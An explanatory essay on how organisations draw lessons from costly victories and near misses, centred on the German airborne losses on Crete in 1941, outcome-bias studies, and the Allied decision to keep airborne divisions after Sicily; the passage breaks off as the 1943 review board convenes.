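# How Decision-Makers Draw Lasting Lessons from Survivable Losses and Near Misses

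## What are survivable losses, near misses and doctrinal lessons?

Armed forces, hospitals, space agencies and companies sometimes suffer serious damage, or narrowly avoid it, and survive. The conclusions their leaders draw can guide decisions for years, and two sets of leaders can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. The best-known case is the battle of Crete. In May 1941 German paratroops and mountain troops took the Mediterranean island from a larger British, Commonwealth and Greek force, but about 4,000 Germans died. Hitler then declared that the days of parachute troops were over. The Allies, as the historian Robert Citino recounts for HistoryNet, studied their own defeat and began to enlarge their airborne forces. Perhaps both were right, since a method that was no longer worthwhile for one army might still be worthwhile for another with more aircraft. To judge whether they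 were, we first need to define survivable losses, near misses and doctrinal lessons.

### The terms

A *capability* is a means of acting that an organisation can use, improve or give up. Examples include parachute assault and autonomous AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. NATO (2025) defines a capability as "the ability to create an effect" by combining doctrine, organisation, training, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and the means of working with allies. By that definition, an army that keeps its parachutes but stops training people to jump will slowly lose the capability without anyone deciding to give it up.

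*Doctrine* is an organisation's settled rules about which capabilities it uses, when and how, such as a rule that paratroops may land only where ground forces can soon reach them. NATO counts doctrine as one component of a capability, but it helps to distinguish the two because a loss often changes the rules while leaving the means intact. Commander Shannon Wells, a former doctrine officer at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, quotes the alliance's view that doctrine is "authoritative, but requires judgement in application". Hospitals and companies seldom use the word, but they have such rules too. The organisational theorists Levitt and March (1988) observe that behaviour in an organisation is based on routines, which include rules, procedures, conventions, strategies and technologies. A lesson that becomes part of these routines can remain in use after everyone who remembers the event has gone.

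A *survivable loss* is heavy enough to force a reassessment but not to end the organisation or its campaign. German airborne troops suffered one around The Hague in May 1940. They seized three airfields, could not hold them and left some 1,200 prisoners in Dutch hands, but Germany still won the campaign quickly. A *costly victory* is an operation that reached its objective with losses that shocked its leaders, as on Crete. It is harder to interpret than a plain defeat. Most people agree that something went wrong after a defeat, but after a costly victory one party can accurately cite the objective achieved and another the casualties.

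Some theorists think organisations should seek out small losses. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, cites the management scholar Sim Sitkin's proposal for a deliberate "strategy of small losses", which would let an organisation learn from failures it can survive. Levy adds that managers can do this more easily than statesmen who face threats to national security.

A *near miss* is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, partly by chance, as when a nurse leaves a bed railing down overnight and the patient happens not to roll over. This definition follows Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), which counts events "in which chance played a role in averting failure" as near misses. Other fields define the term differently. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* uses it for an incident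 that does not reach the patient, which includes both the lowered railing and a wrong prescription that a pharmacist catches. These are different kinds of evidence, because the pharmacist's catch shows that a safeguard worked at least once, whereas no safeguard would have prevented an injury if the patient had rolled over.

The same event can fit more than one of these categories. The German operation on Crete was both a costly victory and a near miss. A committee of former German officers wrote in the U.S. Department of the Army's *Airborne Operations* (1951) that the whole operation was at one time "within a hair's breadth of disaster". A commander who remembered only the victory would have missed the evidence of how close it came to failing.

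A *lasting lesson* is a conclusion that people draw from an event and keep acting on after the circumstances of the event have passed. One of Levy's examples is the "Copenhagen complex". In 1807 the British captured the fleet of neutral Denmark at Copenhagen, and the memory of it influenced German decisions for a century. A lasting lesson need not be true, and Levy treats incorrect learning as an important source of policy change.

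### Four responses

After a survivable loss or a near miss, an organisation can do four things with the capability involved. Suppose a patient dies during a heart operation that the hospital performs regularly.

| Response | What happens to the capability | What the hospital does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | Its use continues under the same rules | Treats the death as one of the expected failures and operates next week |
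| Change how it is used | Its use continues under different rules | Keeps operating, but no longer on patients with a second illness |
| Suspend it until a condition is met | Its use stops, and someone states what would allow it to restart | Stops until an outside surgeon has reviewed the last fifty cases |
| Abandon it | Its use stops with no condition for a return | Closes the programme and lets the surgeons go |

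A suspension differs from an abandonment in having a stated condition for resuming. If nobody is assigned to check whether the condition holds, or if it is too vague to check, the suspension turns into an abandonment by neglect. Similarly, a change of rules can amount to carrying on as before if the new rules are written down but not followed.

Each of the four labels also needs a scope. According to the Department of the Army pamphlet, Germany carried out only two large airborne operations, in the Netherlands in 1940 and on Crete in 1941. It used paratroops on a smaller scale on the Greek island of Leros in 1943 and in the Ardennes in 1944, and its parachute units kept improving throughout. Germany therefore gave up large airborne assaults but not small ones. When any organisation announces that it has stopped doing something, the scope of that claim needs the same check.

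### Two errors

An *overcorrection* is a change that is larger or lasts longer than the evidence from the event justifies. An *under-reaction* is a change that is smaller or shorter than the evidence justifies, or no change when the evidence justifies one. The hospital overcorrects if it closes its programme over a single death that fell within the expected rate, and under-reacts if it carries on as before after a review has found that the surgeon was drunk.

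Neither error is confined to one of the four responses. The evidence sometimes supports abandonment, and Citino finds it hard to argue with Hitler's reasoning about Crete. The duration of a response matters as much as its size. A ban that was sensible in the month after an accident can be an overcorrection ten years later if it stays in place after the equipment has changed. Levy holds that inferences from experience, and the myths that grow around them, often influence policy far more than the ordinary rules of evidence would warrant. His claim is mainly about overcorrection, though a myth of easy success could just as well produce the opposite error.

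The outcome of an event cannot settle which error an organisation made, because a sound decision can end badly and a reckless one can end well. Judging a decision by how it turned out, instead of by what was known when it was made, is called *outcome bias*. In the classic demonstration, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described to 20 students a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. If the figure of 70 applies to those who survive surgery, the operation is a good choice in years of life, because it gives him 13.8 further years on average (0.92 × 15), compared with 10 without it.

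The students rated the physician's decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The same decision averaged 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across seven matched pairs of medical cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. The students knew the odds in both versions, so the death gave them no new information about whether the physician had chosen well.

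Twenty students is a small sample, and some of them remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses beforehand and repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one ending. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. Even participants who said in the same questionnaire that outcomes should not count seemed to be influenced by them, with a gap of 0.64, though the margin of error was wide (0.21 to 1.08).

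Baron and Hershey offer several explanations for outcome bias. One is that judging decisions by their results usually works well enough, and people carry the habit into cases where it does not apply. Another is that a death on the operating table draws attention to the argument against operating, which the person judging the decision had perhaps weighed lightly before. They distinguish outcome bias from *hindsight bias*, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think after the fact that an outcome had been more probable than it looked beforehand. In real inquiries the two biases act together, so the investigator both overestimates how foreseeable the disaster was and judges the decision more harshly because it ended in disaster.

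Outcomes can still be fair evidence in some cases, according to Baron and Hershey. An outcome can hint at what the decision-maker knew, if the judge has no better way to find out. It can also improve the estimate of the odds for similar future decisions, if those odds were uncertain. In their example, someone can learn about the share of red cards in a deck of unknown composition by drawing from it, but not in an ordinary deck where each card is put back, because that share is already known.

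Whether it was right to launch a costly operation is a separate question from whether to launch another. Heavy casualties matter little to the first question if the planners had judged the odds properly from what they could have known, but they may matter a good deal to the second. In 1941 nobody had much experience of large airborne assaults, so the odds of success were almost unknown and the assault on Crete was informative. It is less clear whether it was evidence about airborne assaults in general or only about assaults against an enemy who knows they are coming.

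### Why these events are hard to learn from

Organisations have few such events to learn from. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) examined how organisations use infrequent events to interpret their history, and concluded that the methods organisations use do not guarantee valid knowledge or better performance. A single outcome provides limited evidence. Suppose a hospital thinks its operation is equally likely to have a death rate of 8% or 16%. After one death, it should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 67%, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the lower rate is correct. After one survival instead, it should lower the probability of the higher rate only slightly, from 50% to about 48%.

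Near misses can ease the shortage in fields where they are common. The nursing study notes that in hospitals they occur more often than harmful events, and they reveal weak points without harming the patient. The study also finds that they are harder to understand and learn from than actual harm. For the rarest and largest dangers, even near misses are isolated events.

Chance also plays a large part in how such events end. On Crete, a New Zealand battalion commander who had lost contact with the units beside him withdrew overnight from the hill overlooking the most important airfield, and the Germans found the hill empty in the morning. If his radios had worked, the German plan would have been no better or worse, but both sides might have drawn a quite different lesson. Anyone who judges a plan by its result is partly measuring this kind of luck.

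Decision-makers also cannot see how the option they rejected would have turned out. A hospital that closes its heart surgery programme never learns which of its later patients an operation would have saved. Germany made advanced preparations for an airborne capture of Malta in 1942 but never carried them out, so no one can compare the losses it avoided with the gains it gave up. In a laboratory, experimenters can reveal the outcome of the rejected option. Baron and Hershey did so with money gambles and found that people judged a choice more favourably when the rejected option turned out poorly. Outside the laboratory, people have to imagine that outcome, and they can imagine whatever supports their view. An organisation that abandoned a capability and suffered no further losses from it will therefore look prudent even if it overcorrected.

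The people who judge these events also usually have a stake in the verdict. General Kurt Student proposed the Crete operation, commanded it, and later contributed to the pamphlet that assessed it for the American army. Few people knew more about the subject or had more reason to defend the parachute arm. Subordinates can face pressure to stay silent. Levy cites Lloyd Etheredge's explanation that the US government failed to learn from the Bay of Pigs, the botched 1961 invasion of Cuba, because subordinates put themselves at risk if they told the truth. Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes become more useful as evidence when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew. Outside judges therefore have a legitimate reason to rely on results, which can let outcome bias into an honest inquiry.

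Scrutiny is also uneven. Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Similarly, Dillon and Tinsley found that people rated managers who had near misses almost as highly as managers who succeeded. When an inquiry does take place, it has to produce an account that the organisation will accept, which may not be accurate. March and colleagues describe a balance between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right.

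## Why did Hitler give up large airborne assaults after winning on Crete?

Hitler said that parachute troops depend on surprise and that surprise was now used up. He probably believed this, but it only partly explains why he gave up large airborne assaults. The battle had wrecked much of the German air transport fleet, the invasion of the Soviet Union began three weeks after it ended, and the next large landing would have depended on Italian allies whom Hitler did not trust. The fighting on Crete also suggests that the choice of landing sites did more harm than the loss of surprise.

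### How the Germans took the island

In April 1941 the German army overran mainland Greece, and many of the British and Commonwealth troops who escaped went to Crete. On 15 April General Student, head of the airborne corps, submitted his plan to capture the island from the air. On the same day the army proposed taking Malta, the British island base south of Sicily. Mason (2002), in *Falling From Grace*, recounts that Student's strongest argument was that British bombers on Crete could just reach the Romanian oil fields that would supply the coming invasion of the Soviet Union. Hitler chose Crete, on condition that the operation did not delay that invasion.

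The German commanders disagreed about where to land. General Löhr, whose air fleet had overall control, wanted to land everyone in the west, between the airfield at Maleme and the town of Canea, and advance eastwards from there. Student wanted to drop troops at seven points at once and let the pockets spread until they met. According to *The Seizure of Crete (Operation MERKUR)*, an American army study of the campaign, Löhr's plan would have left two airfields in British hands and might have led to long fighting in the mountains. Student's would have spread the men so thinly that the air force could not support them all. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, adopted a compromise that targeted the airfields at Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion and the area around Canea. Germany had too few transport aircraft to carry all the paratroops together, so about half would jump in the morning and half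 in the afternoon.

The plan called for about 15,000 men to arrive by air and 7,000 by sea. The one army division trained for air landings was guarding the Romanian oil fields and could not arrive in time, so a mountain division with no airborne experience took its place. General Bernard Freyberg of New Zealand commanded the defenders, about 27,500 British and Commonwealth troops and 14,000 Greeks, though many of them were short of weapons. The campaign study puts the German air force's estimate of the garrison at only 5,000 combat troops. Citino's HistoryNet article gives a German estimate of 15,000, which was still far too low. The German Twelfth Army apparently had better information from local agents, but the air force refused to consider it.

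The defenders knew an attack was coming. British agents in Greece reported the build-up, and British codebreakers were reading German air force signals, a source known as Ultra. Mason writes that Freyberg learned from Ultra where, when and in what strength the Germans would arrive. Richter (2013), in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*, doubts that Freyberg knew how reliable this information was, because his superiors had apparently told him it came from an agent. Freyberg still expected the main attack from the sea and kept many of his troops near the shore. The British had also studied the German orders for the 1940 landings in Holland and built their fortifications accordingly. The Germans learned this only after the battle, from captured documents.

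The first gliders and parachutists came down around Maleme and Canea on the morning of 20 May. Most paratroopers carried only a pistol, four hand grenades and a knife. Their other weapons came down in separate containers, many of which landed among the defenders. The general commanding the airborne division died on the way when his glider broke up.

Headquarters in Athens knew almost nothing of this. All but seven of the transport aircraft had returned, and the commanders took that as a sign that the landing was going well. They sent the second wave to Retimo and Heraklion, but dust on the Greek airfields and slow refuelling delayed it by about three hours. By the time it arrived, the supporting aircraft were running out of fuel and had to turn back. The paratroops then jumped in small groups over more than two hours. At Heraklion, by Mason's account, one battalion of 480 men lost 312 killed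 and 108 wounded in twenty minutes. That evening the Germans did not securely hold any airfield.

The Germans' chance came at Maleme, where the New Zealanders left the hill above the airfield during the night. Student sent a pilot to find out whether an aircraft could land on the airfield and take off again, and it could. He then dropped about 550 paratroops who had missed the first day's flights, and on the afternoon of 21 May the first transports brought in mountain infantry under artillery fire. The airfield could handle only one aircraft at a time, so a battalion took four hours to land. *Kreta als Beispiel* (Morris, 2014), a study of the airlift, describes a New Zealand brigade commander who watched the transports the next morning and thought the Germans were evacuating.

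The Germans had planned to bring heavy equipment by sea, but the British navy destroyed most of the first convoy and the Germans recalled the second. Nearly all German reinforcements during the decisive days therefore came through Maleme. The mountain troops went around the British positions over heights that the defenders considered impassable. The British navy evacuated about 14,800 men, and the fighting ended on 1 June.

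### The losses

Mason counts 4,054 Germans killed, including 3,119 paratroopers. Morris gives 3,094 dead or missing in the airborne division and 580 in the mountain division. With the aircrew he lists separately, his total is about the same as Mason's.

Totals that include the wounded vary much more. According to *The Seizure of Crete (Operation MERKUR)*, German reports after the battle ranged from 3,986 to 6,453 casualties, while Winston Churchill believed the true number was well over 15,000. Part of the difference came from the convoy. The British thought about 2,500 Germans had drowned, but rescuers picked up most of the men, and Mason puts the deaths at 325. Morris's own figures are also inconsistent, since he gives a total of 5,415 casualties but his figures for the two divisions add up to 6,178.

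Later operations depended on how much of the airborne force remained. Morris's figures imply that the airborne division lost 47% of the roughly 11,000 men it sent into battle. The U.S. Department of the Army pamphlet gives a worse estimate, putting the surviving strength of the parachute troops at about one third.

Transport losses were almost as heavy. Of the 502 Junkers Ju-52 transports in the operation, Morris counts 151 lost and 120 damaged, together 54% of the fleet. At the time, General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, wrote of 170 lost, and the commander of the mountain division estimated 200. On 31 May only 185 were fit to fly.

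### What Hitler concluded, and how we know

According to Mason, Hitler told Student that Crete had shown "that the days of the paratroops are over". He explained that paratroops were a weapon of surprise and that the surprise factor had been "overplayed". Morris reports the same argument in different words and dates the conversation to 19 July 1941, when Hitler spoke to Student at a ceremony for soldiers decorated after Crete. Mason took the remark from Student's memoirs, and both accounts describe it as private, so Student is our only source for it.

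Student had a motive to remember it this way. He had insisted on scattering his troops against Löhr's advice, and if Hitler was acting on a mistaken theory of surprise, Student's plan is less to blame for the end of the airborne arm. But he also wrote after the war that he had miscalculated and that his mistakes had eventually led to the demise of the force he created.

Student's explanation of those mistakes is harder to accept. In 1945 he told American interrogators that he would have concentrated all his parachutists around Maleme if he had known the enemy's true strength and positions. But according to Morris, he received accurate intelligence the evening before the attack and dismissed it. Morris thinks Student was too confident in tactics that had worked before to change his plan in any case.

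Student's testimony about Hitler's attitude has more support. In November 1942 Student wrote in a classified report to Göring that the high command had not undertaken any airborne operations since Crete, and he urged it to start again. Göring would have known if this was untrue, so the report is good evidence that Germany had stopped using its paratroops for airborne operations, though it does not establish Hitler's reason.

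The U.S. Department of the Army pamphlet gives Hitler's reason in its section on German air landings after Crete. He had come to believe that airborne operations could succeed only with complete surprise, which was impossible after Holland and Crete. The narrowness of the victory on Crete strengthened his opinion. The chairman of the committee that wrote the pamphlet was an army staff officer with no airborne command to defend, but Student was a contributor, so the pamphlet is not independent of Student's own account. It also cites Student by name for the claim that Hitler and Göring did not expect the enemy to prepare more large airborne operations either.

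The committee's chronology differs slightly from Student's. The committee wrote that the high command began to doubt after Crete whether such operations were worth the losses, but that Hitler himself lost confidence a year later, during the preparations for Malta. Hitler's remark in July 1941 may therefore have expressed shock more than a settled decision. Student wrote his memoirs knowing what happened later, and could easily have made the remark sound more final than it was.

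Whatever the date of Hitler's decision, he made it without a proper investigation. Morris found no analysis of the battle by the air force high command. The highest-level reports came from Student's corps and Löhr's air fleet, and the air fleet's report is dated 28 November 1941, four months after the ceremony.

### Was there a ban?

Mason writes that Hitler banned parachute operations until 1943, but he cites no written order and says that Hitler never formalised a decision to disband the parachute troops. The force instead grew, as the air force opened more jump schools and gradually quadrupled the number of parachutists it trained. Instructors began teaching recruits to jump with their weapons, which corrected one of the deadliest mistakes on Crete.

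The plan to capture Malta is the strongest evidence that Hitler did not ban large airborne assaults in 1941. British aircraft and ships based there were sinking supply ships bound for General Rommel's army in North Africa, and Hitler agreed in principle to an airborne invasion in 1942. Two parachute regiments moved to Italy, and Student drilled the troops and aircrews to land more accurately and assemble faster. According to Morris, the plan involved 30,000 airborne troops and more than 600 transport aircraft, which would have made it larger than the assault on Crete.

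Hitler rejected the plan to invade Malta at a conference on 21 May 1942, a year and a day after the landings on Crete. He reminded Student of his reluctance to use parachute troops, but the objection that Morris quotes was about the Italian navy. Hitler said the Italian ships would leave as soon as the British fleet appeared, and "you will be sitting on the island alone" with the paratroops. According to the U.S. Department of the Army pamphlet, he also expected the Italians to leak every detail of the plan and had no confidence in the Italian troops who would have made up the rest of the force. Mason adds that he did not want the casualties of another Crete.

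Germany made no parachute landings at all between May 1941 and July 1943. It then made several smaller ones, and Mason counts seven airborne operations after Crete:

| Date | Place | Force | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 1943 | Sicily | About a regiment | Reinforced German troops by jumping behind their lines |
| September 1943 | Monte Rotondo, near Rome | One battalion | Captured the Italian army headquarters |
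| September 1943 | Gran Sasso, Italy | Glider troops from a test battalion | Freed Mussolini from captivity |
| September 1943 | Elba | One battalion | The Italian garrison surrendered without firing |
| November 1943 | Leros, Greece | Two battalions, with other troops landing from the sea | Took the island from the British within days |
| May 1944 | Drvar, Yugoslavia | About 850 SS paratroops | Narrowly failed to catch the partisan leader Tito |
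| December 1944 | The Ardennes, Belgium | About 1,000 men | Scattered widely and failed |

Mason goes too far in concluding that Student had corrected every error of Crete by 1943. Five of the air force's six operations succeeded, as Mason points out (the SS planned the seventh, Drvar, by itself), but none of the seven was a large assault on a prepared enemy, the kind of operation Hitler had been judging after Crete. On Elba and at Gran Sasso the Germans met no resistance, and on Sicily they landed among their own troops. The improvements in training also did not last. According to the Department of the Army pamphlet, only about a fifth of the paratroopers in the Ardennes could jump fully equipped with weapons.

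The Ardennes failure does not support Hitler's view much better. The force was too small and poorly trained, the weather was bad, and the Allies controlled the air. The committee thought it would be wrong to judge airborne operations by an attempt that lacked almost every condition for success.

No order banning large airborne assaults is known. Taken literally, Hitler's remark to Student conflicts with both his interest in Malta in 1942 and the airborne operations he allowed from 1943.

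### Other reasons to stop

The loss of transport aircraft would have restricted airborne operations whatever Hitler thought. Morris writes that 1941 was the first year in which Germany lost more Ju-52s than it built, and that production did not exceed losses for the rest of the war. To keep the transport squadrons going, the air force took aircraft and instructors from its pilot schools. New pilots then had less practice at flying large aircraft in formation, a skill they would have needed for a mass drop.

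This shortage of transport aircraft explains the lack of large airborne assaults in 1943 and 1944 better than it explains the decision about Malta. In 1942 the planners thought they could assemble more than 600 transports, and none of the reasons Hitler is known to have given for cancelling the Malta assault concerned a lack of aircraft. The planners may have been too optimistic, though. When the German Sixth Army needed supplies by air at Stalingrad the following winter, the air force took aircraft from its schools and staffs and still found only about 600.

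The war against the Soviet Union drew away parachutists as well as aircraft. When it began in June 1941, Germany had too few parachutists left for another large operation, so Hitler had little choice. From September the survivors fought as infantry near Leningrad. According to *The Seizure of Crete (Operation MERKUR)*, a shortage of trained ground troops after October 1941 compelled the high command to use airborne units in this way. But the shortage does not explain why Germany made no drops in Russia, where Mason thinks they could have been highly effective. He attributes the use of paratroops as infantry partly to Hitler's low opinion of airborne warfare. If he is right, sending them to fight as infantry in Russia was partly a result of Hitler's turn away from airborne assaults, as well as a cause of it.

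Hitler's distrust of the Italians explains well why he cancelled the Malta landing, but it does not explain why he gave up large airborne assaults that Germany could have carried out alone.

Hitler was right that the Germans had lost surprise on Crete, but it was less clear that they had lost it for good. The U.S. Department of the Army pamphlet accepts part of his argument. Surprise had been easy in Holland because nobody had seen such an attack before, and that could not happen twice. After that, an attacker had to choose the time and place carefully and keep preparations secret, which the Germans had failed to do before Crete. Field Marshal Albert Kesselring, who helped plan the Malta landing, commented in the same pamphlet that surprise had become harder but remained possible. The Malta planners intended to fly in very low, where radar would have difficulty detecting the aircraft.

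Hitler also could not have known how much the British had learned from Ultra, because German military intelligence believed that its codes were unbreakable. He saw that the enemy had been ready and concluded that everyone now understood airborne assault. But the enemy had been ready partly because of a leak that Germany could have closed if it had known about it. The leak may make his caution over Malta look wiser, because if the British could still read the relevant signals in 1942, they might have been similarly prepared for paratroops there.

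The committee's conclusion had more to do with resources. Large airborne operations need a great deal of equipment, outstanding troops and time to train them, so they are "expensive", and from 1941 Germany was "poor" compared with its enemies. This explains more than any of the other reasons, because it accounts for both the shift to smaller drops and how the Allies could reasonably expand their airborne forces while Germany stopped using its own on a large scale. However, it is weaker as an account of Hitler's thinking, because he is not known to have argued this way.

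### Was the lesson sound?

Historians who defend Hitler's conclusion start with the casualties. Citino argues in HistoryNet that the operation destroyed the division that carried it out. He blames haste, poor intelligence and an overcomplicated plan, all of which were common in German operations. If these faults were habitual, Hitler had good reason to expect them again. But this argument is about German planning, while Hitler's stated conclusion was about parachute troops in general.

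Mason thinks Hitler drew the wrong conclusion, because the real failure was Student's tactics. Richter also calls the conclusion wrong, but he emphasises Ultra and very poor German reconnaissance. He thinks the later landings on Leros and the neighbouring island of Kos showed that airborne troops could succeed when they had precise, limited aims. However, he adds that the Allied attack on Arnhem in 1944 had strategic aims, failed to achieve them and led to losses similar to those on Crete. Richter rejects the idea that airborne warfare was finished, but his evidence gives some support to avoiding the largest and most ambitious assaults.

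The battle lets us compare lost surprise with bad tactics, because the same forewarned defenders faced all the landings. West of Maleme, Freyberg had left the ground beyond a river unoccupied. One German battalion and part of another landed there without losses, collected their weapons and attacked. East of the airfield, another battalion of the same regiment, about 600 strong, landed among the New Zealanders, and almost 400 of its men died. The next day, four more companies jumped near Maleme as reinforcements. Two landed on well-hidden enemy positions, where the defenders nearly wiped them out, while the other two joined the attack on the airfield.

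If the loss of surprise had been enough to doom a landing, all these units should have suffered alike. The difference supports the critics who blame the tactics. The comparison is small, though, and the two causes are connected. Defenders who know an attack is coming can occupy more of the ground where landing would otherwise be safe, and Freyberg could have covered the river bank if he had seen the danger.

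The critics also disagree about which tactics were at fault. Student came to regret dispersing his troops along a front of 75 miles. General Eugen Meindl, who led the assault at Maleme until he was wounded, was harsher, writing that Student had big ideas but no conception of how to carry them out. Meindl wanted a single strong point of attack from the beginning. The U.S. Department of the Army pamphlet argues that neither man was wholly right. The scattered pockets of troops had nearly led to disaster, but once reinforcements were arriving at Maleme, they kept the defenders elsewhere from moving freely.

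The second fault Kesselring identified was that the paratroops had landed too close to defended objectives. He would have landed most of them together in one area away from the enemy's guns, then captured the airfield and port by ordinary infantry attack. *The Seizure of Crete (Operation MERKUR)* contains much the same advice. This second fault fits the pattern at Maleme better than dispersal alone does, since the units that did well there were the ones that landed out of the defenders' reach. The Germans could have corrected both faults, and they were already correcting some of the others in their training for Malta.

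Hitler overcorrected in concluding that parachute troops had no future, because one badly planned operation against a forewarned enemy could not establish that. His actual decisions are easier to defend. After losing so many men and aircraft, Germany could hardly have repeated Crete in the summer of 1941. Even the committee, which considered his basic attitude wrong, allowed that special circumstances may have justified cancelling the Malta landing.

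Germany's treatment of its airborne forces after that is harder to defend. Nobody seems to have set out what would have to change before large assaults could resume. Because Germany launched no more of them, its leaders gathered no new evidence about whether Hitler was right, a pattern psychologists call the hot stove effect. Germany spread its trained parachutists across ordinary infantry battles. By the summer of 1944 about 160,000 men were serving in German airborne units, but Mason estimates that only 15% of them could jump. He found no sign that Student had tried to gather the trained men into a single regiment.

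Hitler did reconsider in February 1943, authorising a second parachute division after the Allies had used paratroops in North Africa. By then Germany was losing control of the air and the means to use such a division. When the Allies invaded France in June 1944, Göring proposed a large airborne operation as part of the counterattack. According to the U.S. Department of the Army pamphlet, the high command refused because the paratroops were already fighting on the ground, their training was inadequate for a drop, and the air force could not have protected their transports.

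## Why did the Allies build airborne forces after Crete and keep them after Sicily?

Three Allied airborne divisions opened the June 1944 invasion that Göring hoped to counter with paratroops. Britain and the United States had begun training parachutists before Crete, and the German capture of the island persuaded them to build much larger forces. Their airborne landings in Sicily in July 1943 went so badly that General Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the invasion, advised against keeping airborne divisions. The American army kept them because its chief of staff, General George Marshall, ordered an inquiry and a full-scale trial before deciding, and the trial succeeded. The Allies could also supply the aircraft, which Germany no longer could.

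### What the Allies saw in Crete

Britain and the United States both started from the German airborne successes of 1940. That summer the American army formed a test platoon of 48 volunteers under two officers. Ellis (1946), in *The Airborne Command and Center*, the army's official account, writes that its first guide was German tactics in Holland and Belgium. Britain started from nothing the same year, and one senior air force officer complained that he had to introduce a completely new arm "at about five minutes' notice".

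In 1940 German paratroops had opened the way for an army already advancing overland, but on Crete they took an island almost entirely from the air. James Gavin, then a captain teaching tactics at the American military academy, read the reports and thought the Germans had found a "new dimension in tactics". According to HistoryNet, he immediately decided to become a paratrooper. He later helped write the US Army's first manual on airborne tactics, issued in May 1942, and commanded the 82nd Airborne Division.

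The American army had formed a test platoon almost a year before Crete, so *The Knollwood Maneuver*, Piasecki's history of the American trial, goes a little too far in calling the battle the event that finally caused the War Department to develop its own airborne capability. Piasecki also shows that the idea of whole airborne divisions reached the Americans through Britain. William Lee, the head of the American airborne command, visited England in 1942 and learned that the British were gathering their airborne units into divisions. He recommended the same to General Lesley McNair, who oversaw the training of the army's ground forces, and two weeks later McNair told him there would be two such divisions. The army created the 82nd and 101st Airborne Divisions that August.

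According to *From Crete to Normandy*, Churchill responded to Crete by ordering the creation of Britain's 1st Airborne Division. The British had a use in mind for it. The head of the British army wrote that landing an airborne division behind the defended beaches of Europe "may offer the only means of obtaining a footing" there. Germany had no comparable need after 1941, because its armies could reach most of the fighting on foot.

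The Allies copied the German airborne forces but changed some of their methods. Allied paratroops jumped with their weapons instead of having to find them in containers on the ground. Ritchie's *Learning the Hard Way*, a comparison of German and Allied airborne operations, adds that Britain and the United States invested far more heavily in gliders, which could carry heavier equipment. In response to the loss of Maleme, the British air force also formed its own ground troops, the RAF Regiment, in February 1942 to defend airfields.

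British estimates of German casualties on Crete, including Churchill's, were far too high, so Britain's enthusiasm for airborne forces probably did not come from being unaware of the losses. Ritchie writes that British intelligence studied the battle very closely, though he finds it unclear whether its work influenced early Allied plans. The two studies he cites date from November 1941 and March 1942, so the expansion was under way before the more detailed lessons could have had much effect. What American officers knew is less clear. HistoryNet implies that Gavin understood the losses had been heavy, but he may not have known that they had crippled the German airborne division.

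### Sicily

The Allies had little airborne combat experience before Sicily. In November 1942 an American battalion flew overnight from England to capture two airfields in Algeria. Most of the 39 aircraft ran short of fuel and landed wherever they could. Some of the paratroops marched to one of the airfields, but troops landed by sea had taken it before they arrived. A British battalion then jumped 50 miles behind the front in Tunisia to support an offensive that the army cancelled. General Frederick Browning, who commanded the British airborne division, concluded that headquarters needed airborne officers on their staffs. Ritchie thinks he was right, but the planners of the Sicily landings did not properly follow his advice.

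The first landing in Sicily was a British glider assault on the night of 9 July 1943. *Operation Ladbroke*, a short account of the mission, puts the force at 1,730 men in 144 gliders, sent to capture a bridge and occupy Syracuse. It was the first glider attack attempted at night. Most of the gliders were American Wacos, which the British pilots had not flown before. According to Ritchie, the pilots had trained on them for an average of four and a half hours, including 1.2 hours in the dark. The air force's adviser on airborne operations protested that inexperienced crews could not carry out such an attack on a dark night.

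The division had rehearsed, but mostly in easier conditions. Its war diary, reproduced by the Pegasus Archive, records an exercise on 20 June in which about 90 gliders landed on an airfield in daylight. Only 12 landed in open country at night, as all of them would have to do in Sicily.

The National WWII Glider Pilots Association counts 68 Waco gliders lost in the sea that night and only 49 that reached land. It puts the losses at 605 officers and men, more than half of them presumed drowned. That is about a third of the force, if the casualty count and the force total cover the same people.

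The American parachute drops went wrong in other ways. On the first night, winds of 35 knots blew the transports off course and scattered a regiment far from its drop zones. On 11 July a second regiment flew in over a sea full of Allied ships. The planners had tried to warn the ships, but the gunners had standing orders to fire at any aircraft. Piasecki reports that the gunners shot down 23 of the 144 transports and badly damaged 37 more, and that 318 paratroopers and airmen were killed or wounded. The Americans lost 16% of the transports to friendly fire in a single night, compared with the roughly 30% that the Germans lost in the whole battle of Crete.

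Like Crete, Sicily was a costly victory. The Allies took the island within six weeks. Ritchie thinks the airborne troops played an important part in deepening the beachhead, even though only a small minority landed accurately. But he points out that help from the beaches reached them quickly and that the Italians resisted only weakly at first. He thinks the plans were flawed from the beginning because hardly any airmen in the world had the training to carry them out.

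### The inquiry and the test

After the campaign, Eisenhower wrote to Marshall that the American army should not have airborne units as large as a division because they were too difficult to control in combat, though he did not propose giving up paratroops. McNair had reached a similar view and was ready to recommend keeping only parachute units of battalion size or smaller. These proposals would have limited the Americans to roughly the kind of small airborne operations that Germany continued to carry out after 1942.

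Marshall did not decide on Eisenhower's advice straight away. In September 1943 a board of officers met at Camp Mackall in North Carolina to review every Allied and Axis airborne operation. Its members included commanders of parachute and glider units and veterans of the transport squadrons that had dropped troops in the wrong places. Its chairman, Major General Joseph Swing, had advised Eisenhower on airborne matters in the Mediterranean and now commanded one of the five divisions that the army might disband. Swing knew the subject well, but he had almost as strong a stake in the result as Student had in the assessment of Crete.

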